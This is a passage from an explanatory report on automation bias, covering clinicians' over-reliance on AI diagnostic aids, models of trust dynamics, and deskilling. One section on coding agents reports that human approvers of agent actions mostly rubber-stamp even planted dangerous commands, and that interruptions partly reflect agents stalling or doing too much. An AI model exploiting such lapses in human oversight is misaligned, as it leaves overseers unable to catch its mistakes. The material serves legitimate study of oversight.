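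The medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* also seem to have had difficulty telling whether AI had helped them. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using it and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy did not change, so they apparently knew that it had changed their minds.

### Error rates in the laboratory and at work

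Most of the tools in these experiments were wrong far more often than an airline or a hospital would knowingly accept. Skitka's aid failed on 12% of events, and doctors in the flawed-advice group of the ChatGPT trial received advice with errors in half of their cases. Sánchez discusses a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, a rate he considers far above that of systems in clinical use. Researchers use such high error rates because, if a tool failed once in 1,000 cases, a participant would have to work through several thousand cases to see a few failures.

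These experiments could underestimate or overestimate how often people follow a tool's errors at work. Their high error rates make people suspicious and give them practice in catching mistakes, so users of a reliable tool might follow an even larger share of its errors. Even the Berlin students had seen only 18 correct diagnoses before the first wrong one. But no patient suffers when a participant gets a laboratory case wrong, so participants may check less carefully than they would at work. Researchers also choose which errors to plant, and these may be easier or harder to spot than a real tool's errors.

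The number of errors that get through also depends on how often the tool is wrong, as in the invoice example. Skitka's students caught about half of their aid's failures but made about six extra errors per 100 events.

A Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez also reviews, provides some evidence on the net effect in real use. Readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard method, in which two readers examine each set of images. If the AI had led readers to overlook many cancers they would otherwise have found, more cancers should have come to light between screenings. The rate of these cancers was slightly lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, although the difference could be due to chance. The trial covered one national programme and one AI system. Its figures show that any harm from following the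 AI's mistakes did not outweigh the benefit, but they do not show how often readers followed those mistakes.

Tools in real use can be as unreliable as those in the laboratory. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Hospital staff had not recognized how poorly it performed. Sánchez explains that they see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how a model performs across thousands of patients.

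## Are experienced staff less prone to over-reliance than newcomers?

Experience can mean skill in the work or time with the tool. Skill in the work is what someone can do unaided, such as reading a mammogram. Time with the tool is how long they have used a particular system and how many of its mistakes they have seen. People also differ in their general knowledge of how AI systems work and tend to fail. Anyone can have one of these without the others. A doctor can treat sepsis for twenty years without learning how often a particular warning model misses it, and a recent graduate may understand machine learning well but still miss a subtle tumour.

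Most experiments that compare experienced people with newcomers measure skill in the work, usually by job title or years in practice. The participants are typically new to the tool, so they have had no chance to learn its weaknesses. Even after long use, people may learn little about those weaknesses if the tool rarely fails, as with the GPS on the Royal Majesty.

### Radiologists at three levels of experience

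In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard code for what a breast image shows, which doctors use to decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a category presented as an AI system's suggestion, but the researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

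When the AI suggested the correct category, the three groups did about equally well. Inexperienced radiologists categorized 79.7% of the mammograms correctly, moderately experienced ones 81.3% and very experienced ones 82.3%. When the AI suggested the wrong category, these figures fell to 19.8%, 24.8% and 45.5%. The very experienced radiologists were then right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of the mammograms wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too serious a category.

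The very experienced group had only five radiologists, averaging more than 15 years of experience, and the other groups had 11 each, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Dratsch said in the release that he had expected wrong suggestions to influence the less experienced radiologists, but was surprised that they affected the highly experienced ones too.

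Nobody read the mammograms without the AI, so the figures do not show how much harm the wrong suggestions did. A very experienced radiologist might score 45.5% because she follows the AI less often, or because she is right more often when she doesn't follow it. A simple model can roughly separate the two. Let a be the share of mammograms a radiologist would get right alone, and r the share of suggestions she adopts without question, whether they are right or wrong. Then

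accuracy with right suggestions = a + r(1 − a)

accuracy with wrong suggestions = a(1 − r)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves r. For the inexperienced radiologists, r is 79.7% − 19.8%, or about 60%, and a is about 49%. For the very experienced ones, r is about 37% and a is about 72%. On these estimates, the very experienced radiologists follow the AI less and are right more often when they judge for themselves. The model assumes that all the mammograms are equally difficult and that people adopt wrong suggestions as readily as right ones. If experts can tell some of the wrong suggestions from the right ones, the estimates will be off.

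The model also helps explain why juniors gain most from correct advice. The gain is r(1 − a), so it is largest for someone who often takes the advice and would often have been wrong without it. On the estimates above, right suggestions raise the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the very experienced ones' by about 10. The loss from wrong advice is r × a. Juniors follow the AI more often, which increases their loss, but they also have fewer right answers to lose. The estimated losses are therefore similar, at about 30 points for the inexperienced and 26 for the very experienced. If these estimates are right, the experts did better with wrong suggestions largely because they would have done better without the AI too.

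### Comparisons with unaided work

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists examine 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Each radiologist saw every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with markings from a commercial AI system and once without, so the study could compare the same person's results with and without the AI. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked at least one harmless feature of a blood vessel as an aneurysm.

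Three of the radiologists were residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Without the AI, the residents were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 judgements of places it wrongly marked. With the AI, they were certain in seven. The count for the board-certified radiologists fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and the neuroradiologists' count stayed at 19. The residents also recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these false findings, up from nine without the AI. The neuroradiologists recommended six, down from eight.

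The residents also gained the most from the AI. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, whereas both of the more experienced groups found at least 94% without it. The neuroradiologists read the scans 23% faster with the AI, so they don't seem to have avoided errors by ignoring it.

This is the best evidence that skill protects people from over-reliance, but it comes from only three neuroradiologists. All the AI's mistakes in the experiment were false alarms, so there is no way to tell from it whether the neuroradiologists would have found an aneurysm that the AI had left unmarked. Many of the people reading the scans assumed that the software's makers had designed it to miss very little, and showed little concern about aneurysms it might overlook.

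Students and qualified staff differed less in an experiment with radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations used here. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among the students and 4.3 among the qualified radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among the students and 14.7 among the qualified radiographers.

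Students said they changed their minds after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences in accuracy between the groups were not. Each person saw only three examinations, and more than 40% of participants viewed them on a phone. If the pattern is real, the students changed their minds more often without benefiting more from it.

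The largest of these experiments measured experience in years of clinical work. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, showed 21 photographs of children's eardrums to 259 doctors and medical students in Sweden. Participants had to classify each photograph as showing a normal eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum or an acute infection. They then saw the photographs again in a different order, with a probability for each diagnosis, supposedly from an AI. One of the researchers had made up the probabilities, which favoured the right diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

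In Hedman and colleagues' study, the most experienced doctors, those with at least 11 years of practice, gave up nearly half of their right answers after wrong advice from the AI. Their accuracy on the three photographs fell by 20 percentage points, more than in any other group. The researchers still write that the wrong suggestions did not mislead these doctors. They divide the number of right answers people gave up after wrong advice by the number they kept, and treat only values above 1 as a sign that the AI is misleading people. The ratio for this group was 0.9.

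The table shows the results by experience. Its last two columns convert the researchers' ratios into percentages.

| Clinical experience | Accuracy on the three photographs, without AI | Accuracy on the same photographs, with wrong advice | Right answers given up after wrong advice | Wrong answers kept despite right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students (73) | 35% | 17% | 58% | 52% |
| Up to 5 years (78) | 40% | 24% | 55% | 50% |
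| 6–10 years (74) | 42% | 27% | 52% | 43% |
| 11 years or more (34) | 56% | 36% | 47% | 40% |

The students gave up a right answer after bad advice slightly more often than they corrected a wrong answer after good advice. The most experienced doctors gave up 47% of their right answers after bad advice but corrected 60% of their wrong ones after good advice. More experience apparently went with a better ability to tell good advice from bad, rather than with a general reluctance to follow the AI.

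The result for wrong advice is less certain than the result for right advice, because it rests on only three photographs, which were harder than the others even without the AI. Some of the changes also had nothing to do with bad advice, since people across all groups abandoned about 9% of the right answers that the AI had agreed with. Hedman and colleagues also acknowledge that a doctor can work for 11 years without examining many ears.

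The largest difference between newcomers and experienced staff comes from the study with the smallest sample. In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to judge from children's medical records whether each child had autism. Each clinician reviewed four cases, two of them with an AI that underlined relevant behaviour in the text and suggested a diagnosis. When the suggestion was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67% of the time, which works out to none of four decisions and four of six. When the suggestion was right, trainees did slightly better, with 11 of 16 decisions correct against nine of 16 for trained clinicians. That two-decision difference is too small to show that trained clinicians rejected good advice, and the ten decisions made with wrong suggestions are only weak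 evidence that they resisted bad advice.

### How wrong advice affects professionals

These experiments make it likely that skilled people follow wrong advice less often than novices do, but they give no reason to think that skill makes anyone immune. Leroy and colleagues cite earlier research in which certified training and experience as a physician reduced agreement with wrong AI recommendations but did not eliminate it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, reports that clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect AI advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable.

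Older research on automation supports this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that complacency and bias affect both novices and experts, and that simple practice does not remove them. In 1998, Singh, Molloy and colleagues compared pilots with non-pilots and found complacency in the pilots too. That fits the attention account, since flying experience does not let a pilot look at two displays at once.

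Experience may protect people better against an AI's false alarms than against its misses. When an AI marks a spot on a scan, an expert can look at the spot and recognize a harmless loop in a blood vessel. When it marks nothing, the expert has to search the whole image as if the AI weren't there. Some evidence comes from the ten British breast-screening readers who did much worse with AI on the cancers it had missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, reports that the same readers did better with the AI on healthy breasts it had wrongly marked, correctly giving the all-clear in 39% of cases with it and 21% without it. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer and shorter fixations on cases where the AI had missed a cancer.

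The neuroradiologists who resisted false alarms fit this idea, as do the qualified air traffic controllers who missed conflicts their aid had not announced. Other results don't fit. In the early cockpit simulations, every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire warning, and Dratsch and colleagues' very experienced radiologists gave the wrong category for most mammograms on which the AI had made a specific wrong suggestion. A fire warning leaves little time to investigate, which might explain the pilots' response, but the radiologists' errors are harder to explain. A much better test would give the same experts both false alarms and missed findings, and compare them with novices.

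A large study seems at first to show experts relying heavily on AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked 231 doctors in Turkish emergency departments to check 20 chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, first without and then with an AI's markings. For the collapses that were hardest to see, the share of emergency specialists who would order a CT scan rose from 12.5% without the markings to 55.1% with them. The increase was larger than among general practitioners or residents, and Cırıl and colleagues take it as a sign that experience is not a sufficient safeguard.

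The study cannot show whether specialists over-rely on AI, because the AI was right about every X-ray and they never had to respond to bad advice. The size of the increase in CT orders is also uncertain. In 30.2% of cases, doctors' answers before and after seeing the AI's markings contradicted each other, partly because the survey offered no option for saying that the AI had prompted the scan. Without those cases, the overall rise in CT orders shrinks from 18.6 percentage points to 5.1. The study does suggest that specialists were willing to accept help. If either an initial diagnosis or a later CT order counts as a success, the AI improved specialists' detection of subtle collapses by 29.4 points, almost exactly as much as it improved general practitioners'.

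### Why skill might protect people, and when it gets in the way

An expert's most obvious advantage is having her own answer to compare with the tool's. A novice with no firm opinion about a shadow on a scan has little to check the AI's answer against. Skill also affects how much a person should defer to the tool. Suppose a scan is either normal or abnormal, an AI is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the person using it. If a trainee is right 60% of the time, the AI will be right in about 86% of their disagreements. With a colleague who is right 80% of the time, the AI will be right in about 69% of disagreements. With an expert who is right 95% of the time, it will be right in only about 32%, so she should usually keep her own answer.

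The trainee is therefore sensible to defer in most disagreements, even though he will then follow most of the AI's mistakes. He cannot tell when he should not defer, so following a rule to trust his own judgement more would make him less accurate overall. He needs either better judgement or some sign, from the case or the tool, that a particular answer is doubtful.

Confidence may matter separately from skill. Among the radiologists looking for aneurysms, the more experienced were faster and gave fewer uncertain ratings. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined why radiology residents, who are still in training, revised their assessments after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, some said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their own first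 judgement. When they changed only how confident they were, the main reason was greater trust in the AI, so they may have become more confident without looking at the image again.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University of 319 people who used generative AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking about its output, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The survey relied on self-reports, so it cannot establish that confidence caused better checking or that the checking caught any errors. People who are sure of their ability may also be more inclined to say that they think critically.

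Confidence is also a poor substitute for skill. In the autism experiment, fully trained clinicians were more confident than trainees, but confidence was high whether the AI's suggestion was right or wrong. A confident expert who is mistaken has less reason to reconsider than an unsure trainee.

Lower trust could also protect experts. Qualified radiographers rated their trust in the AI at 3.9 out of 5 before the experiment and 3.0 on average after seeing its diagnoses, while students' ratings fell from 4.1 to 3.5. The AI was wrong on nine of the 21 examinations, so scepticism was appropriate, and the qualified staff's trust fell somewhat more. But this larger drop may be a result of their skill rather than a separate protection, because people who can recognize a wrong diagnosis will come to trust its source less.

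The same scepticism causes errors when the tool is more accurate than the person. An expert who is right 95% of the time rightly overrules an AI that is right 90% of the time. But if a new version is right 99% of the time, it will be right in about 84% of their disagreements. An expert who keeps overruling it out of habit will then make mistakes that a deferential trainee would avoid.

It is less clear how often this happens. Leroy and colleagues cite research in several fields in which non-experts preferred an algorithm's decisions and experts did not. The medical experiments described here show little sign of it. The most experienced doctors in the ear study rejected correct advice less often than anyone else, and the emergency specialists readily acted on correct alerts. But both groups were using a tool for the first time, in an exercise where they had no professional standing to defend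 and were not responsible for a patient.

Responsibility can also lead experts to follow the AI when they don't believe it. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel obliged to follow up anything the AI had marked because of the possible legal consequences, even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of a positive AI finding, so a radiologist who disagrees with the AI has to explain why. An expert's better judgement may therefore have less effect at work than in an experiment, where disagreeing with the AI doesn't have these consequences.

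### Does knowing about AI help?

A little knowledge of AI could make people less careful about relying on it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested this in an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft and could revise their answers after receiving advice. Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject the algorithm's advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

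The experiment's size is a great advantage, but its participants were members of the public, not professionals who identify aircraft, so the result cannot show how knowledge of AI combines with skill in the work. It does suggest that someone who has used a few AI tools and read about their successes could be at greater risk of over-reliance than someone who knows nothing about AI.

Formal teaching about AI has not removed the problem either. In the Pakistani trial, ChatGPT's flawed recommendations misled doctors who had all been trained in using AI. The trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it included no untrained doctors for comparison. Knowing that language models invent things is useful, but a doctor needs medical knowledge to tell which of six diagnoses is invented.

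### Seniority or generation?

Experiments on how clinicians read scans with AI tend to have few participants. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 experiments in which clinicians diagnosed cancer with and without AI, and the median number of readers was 5.5. Splitting so few people by experience leaves two or three in each group, so one unusually careful senior clinician can look like an effect of seniority. Having them read more scans doesn't solve this, because the extra judgements still come from the same few people.

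A second problem would remain even with thousands of participants. All these experiments compared juniors and seniors at a single moment, and the two groups differ in more than years of practice. In the aneurysm experiment, the three residents were all women aged 26 to 30, and the three neuroradiologists were all men aged 36 to 50. Nothing suggests that sex or age explains the result, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of either from that of experience.

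Older and younger staff also trained in different periods. Doctors who qualified 20 years ago learned to read scans before current AI existed, and some will remember older detection software that raised many false alarms. Today's trainees have used capable AI since they were students. If seniors are more sceptical, the reason could be their years of practice or when they trained. Selection may also contribute, since people who were poor at the job are more likely to have left before reaching 15 years.

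If practice itself makes people better at resisting wrong advice, today's trainees should improve as they gain experience. But if that resistance comes from having learned the work without AI, trainees may never acquire it, and a team would lose it for good when its older members retired. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly over many years, or compare doctors with equal years of practice who had trained with and without AI.

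## How does a person's trust in a tool change with use?

Most of what researchers know about how trust changes comes from experiments lasting between half an hour and three days, because following the same staff for years is expensive. Participants rate their trust repeatedly as the tool succeeds and fails.

### What people expect before they start

Researchers long thought that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, a belief they called the perfect automation schema. It predicts that people will trust a machine more than a human adviser at first, but lose more trust in the machine after a mistake, because they expect mistakes from humans but not from machines. If so, over-reliance should be worst on a newcomer's first day, and a single visible error should greatly reduce it.

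Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, tested how trust in advice changes, using a simulated medical X-ray task online. They told participants that the advice came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included failures, then became perfect again. Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the novice least. Trust grew at first, fell after the failures and then recovered. Participants were as forgiving of the AI as of the humans.

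So people expected less of the AI than of an expert, and they did not lose extra trust in it when it failed. But they expected more of it than of a novice, which might reconcile this result with the older ones. If the human advisers in earlier experiments seemed no more skilled than the participants, the machine would have looked better by comparison.

### How trust grows, drops and recovers

In 1992, Lee and Moray published an early experiment that tracked trust over time. Participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control by hand or leave on automatic. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 60 runs over three days and rated their trust after each one. Trust rose slightly while the pumps worked and fell sharply when a pump failed on the 26th run and again on the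 40th.

Lee and Moray then built a model in which trust after each run depended partly on trust after the previous run. In such a model, a fault lowers trust, which recovers only gradually once the pump is working again.

Yang and colleagues ran their own experiment to measure each rise and fall in trust. Seventy-five people, with an average age of 23, looked at 150 pictures and then did 40 recognition tests. In each test they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a suggestion from an automated aid and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

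| First answer | Aid's suggestion | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

One wrong suggestion lowered trust roughly as much as three right ones raised it. Failures were common, so their larger effect does not depend on their being rare. After the last test, trust was still higher in more reliable aids, averaging 57 for the least reliable, 74 for the middle one and 82 for the most reliable.

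People also judged the aid partly by their own results. When their first answer was right and the aid's was wrong, they lost more trust in the aid if they switched to its answer than if they kept their own, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. At work, people may learn less about a tool from an error that a colleague catches in time than from one that harms a patient, although both errors are equally informative.

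A correct suggestion increased people's trust in the aid more when they had first been wrong themselves. Since novices are wrong more often, they may come to trust a good tool faster than experts do. This is only an inference, because the experiment compared tests done by the same people and did not compare novices with experts. People who were more inclined to trust machines before the experiment still trusted the aid more after 40 tests.

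The participants found out within seconds whether their answer was right. But a radiologist who accepts a tool's wrong all-clear may think the tool was correct and trust it more as a result, when the error should have lowered her trust.

### The first failure

People handle a tool's first failure worse than later ones, which is called the first-failure effect. The effect describes behavior, but changing trust is an obvious explanation for it, since someone who has never seen a tool fail has little reason to expect a failure.

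The second Berlin experiment fits this quite well, although the numbers are small. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail.

Other researchers have not always replicated the effect. One reason may be that each participant has only one first failure, so even a fairly large experiment produces few observations. The first failure also tends to come when people have had less practice at the task, and they may handle it worse for that reason alone. Experimenters often warn participants that the aid is imperfect, which removes some of the surprise.

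People can also learn from a failure only if they notice it. Skitka's students who followed every wrong instruction handled the last failure no better than the first, perhaps because they never realized the earlier instructions had been wrong. If participants notice the first failure in some experiments and miss it in others, the results will differ even when the tools are equally reliable.

### When an AI corrects an expert

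Experts who work with an AI sometimes make mistakes themselves. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) studied how the correction of such a mistake looks to the person being advised. In their simulation, 157 participants played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course choice, then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or had an AI step in automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

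After a mistake, participants trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use that adviser again. But catching the mistake did not increase their trust in the AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues suggest that a correction shows that the process can recover from errors, but also reveals that the human needed correcting. The AI was right whenever it stepped in and each participant had only one session, so the experiment cannot show whether an AI earns trust by correcting people repeatedly.

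It also did not measure the adviser's own trust in the AI. The best clue is the picture experiment, where people's trust in the aid rose most when it was right and they had been wrong. But those participants had no reputation to protect. An expert whom the tool corrects in front of a client loses some of the client's trust, and may resent the tool or start consulting it in private.

### A model that counts successes and failures

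Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned these findings into a simple model. It represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two numbers, α and β, set the curve's shape. They work like running scores for the tool's successes and failures, and the predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

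trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expected before using the tool. If w_f is larger than w_s, a failure usually moves trust more than a success does. Each new case also matters less as the scores grow, so trust settles down with experience. For a tool that is right with probability r, it settles at

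r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a tool that is right 98% of the time. A veteran has used it on 200 cases and seen four failures, while a newcomer has used it on 30 cases and seen none. Both started from Beta(1,1), which treats every level of trust as equally likely, and both give a failure five times the weight of a success. Then

veteran: (1 + 196) / (1 + 196 + 1 + 4 × 5) = 197/218, or about 0.90

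newcomer: (1 + 30) / (1 + 30 + 1) = 31/32, or about 0.97

If a tool is correct in 98% of cases, about 55% of newcomers would see no failure in their first 30, because the chance of 30 correct results in a row is 0.98 to the power of 30.

Suppose the tool fails on the next case and both notice. The veteran's trust falls from 0.90 to 0.88, and the newcomer's from 0.97 to 0.84. The newcomer would need another 155 successes in a row to get back to 0.97, and a tool that fails 2% of the time rarely has a streak that long. The model reproduces both the sharp drop and the slow recovery.

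The newcomer's trust in the tool (0.97) is closer than the veteran's (0.90) to its actual success rate of 98%. The gap between them arises because failures count more than successes. If they counted equally, the veteran's trust would be about 0.98 and the newcomer's about 0.97.

In this example, newcomers' average trust is about 0.89, slightly below the veteran's, because the 45% who see at least one failure in their first 30 cases end up at 0.83 or lower. Replacing the veteran with a newcomer makes trust less predictable, because it then depends on a few early cases. If newcomers noticed only half of the failures, about 74% would notice none in 30 cases, and the average across all newcomers would rise to about 0.93.

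The model's α and β also don't record what the failures were like. A veteran who has seen the tool fail four times may know that it does poorly on a particular kind of scan, and can check those scans more carefully while relying on the tool for the rest. That knowledge is probably more useful than a slightly lower level of overall trust.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 rounds of a simulated surveillance mission. Participants steered four drones and searched their images for threats, helped by alerts that were right 70% to 90% of the time. The model received each person's trust ratings for the first ten rounds and every tenth round after that, and predicted the ratings in between. Its typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 for a model based on Lee and Moray's. For most people, failures affected trust more than successes did.

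The model did not fit everyone. Four of the 39 people reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did, and other people's trust swung up and down without settling. The model also assumes that users learn at once whether the tool was right and that the tool's reliability never changes. The second assumption fits current AI tools poorly because their makers update them often, so most of a veteran's 200 cases may come from a version that no longer exists.

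### Months of use: the case of coding agents

None of these experiments shows what happens over months of real work. Some of the best evidence on that comes from Claude Code, an AI agent made by Anthropic that writes and runs software. By default, it asks for permission before each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

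Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, which suggests they had not simply become complacent. Users with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or hands back to the user. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

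The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, concluding that experienced users do not intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run without interruption. We would also expect some increase in interruptions even if they were paying no more attention, because users who have turned off permission requests can no longer stop a bad action by refusing permission and have to interrupt instead. Interruptions also do not always reflect careful monitoring. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much.

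The users with 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. The data covered only people who had signed up in the previous five months, so these users must have averaged about five sessions a day. Such keen users might have been more willing than others to let the agent run on their first day. If less keen users gave up, part of the rise in automatic approval would come from the change in the mix of users.

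A person who must approve every action may still not check each one carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

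Anthropic published these figures to support replacing human approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do the job badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not damage anything of theirs. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is what the attention account predicts when requests are nearly always harmless and answering them interrupts other work.

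If real users behave anything like the testers, turning off approval requests gives up very little protection, because they were already complacent when they were clicking "approve". Experienced users may well be supervising differently, with good reason, but the interruption figures are weak evidence that the new way works. Nobody counted how many of the agent's mistakes users caught before and after they changed their habits.

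Users seem to pay more attention to some decisions than to others. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections presumably reflect a preference for another approach rather than an error in the plan, but they show that users don't agree to everything out of habit. Plans also come up less often than permission requests, and the user may be the only one who knows whether a plan is right.

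Users can give an agent more freedom without getting worse results. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which the company's AI rated how well each user understood the task. The agent took about 12 actions per instruction in expert sessions and about five in novice ones. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of the experts' and 4% of the novices' still ended in verified success. The AI based its ratings partly on what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from the rating method.

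Those ratings describe knowledge of the task, not time spent with the tool. Someone with 750 sessions may have learned to let the agent run without learning enough about the task to know when to stop it.

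## Do people who work with AI keep, or ever gain, the skill to check it?

People need to know the work itself to judge when to stop a coding agent or overrule an AI that reads scans. Those who use these tools may lose that knowledge (deskilling) or, if they learned the job with the tool, never gain it (never-skilling). *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling*, a post by the medical education company OnlineMedEd, adds a third term, mis-skilling, for adopting an AI's errors as one's own reasoning.

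Deskilling and never-skilling both weaken checking even if trust stays the same. In the mammography experiment with three levels of experience, the very experienced radiologists would have read an estimated 72% of mammograms correctly without AI, and they adopted about 37% of the AI's suggestions without question. When a suggestion was wrong, they were right about 45% of the time. If their unaided accuracy dropped to 49%, the estimate for the inexperienced group, and they questioned the AI just as often, they would be right only about 31% of the time when it was wrong, but a questionnaire about trust would show no change.

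A deskilled radiologist can remember reading scans alone, so she may notice that she has become slower or less sure. A never-skilled one has no such memory, and her colleagues may not notice her lack of skill either, because her work with the AI looks as good as theirs. In Lenharo (2026), *Is AI ruining our skills?*, the information scientist Kevin Crowston describes such people as "borrowing skills from the AI". Never-skilling is also harder to study. Researchers can detect deskilling by comparing people with their own earlier performance, but to detect never-skilling they need a comparison group who learned the job without the tool, and such people become scarce as the tool spreads.

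### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling among doctors comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

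Late in 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the video screen during colonoscopies. Because the clinics were in a randomized trial, the system was on some days and off others, and doctors could not choose when to use it. Budzyń and colleagues compared the unaided colonoscopies done after the system was introduced with those done in the three months before. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction.

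The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The rate fell at all four clinics. In examinations with the AI switched on, the rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance.

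The doctors don't seem to have missed more of the most dangerous growths. They found about the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and six cancers before the AI was introduced and eight afterwards.

One objection is that the earlier and later patients differed. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, so the rate should have gone up. But the later patients were also slightly younger, which lowers the rate. The analysis adjusted for both, though it split age only into under 60 and 60 or over. The clinics also did not record why more than a third of the patients needed a colonoscopy, and no statistical method can fully adjust for that missing information.

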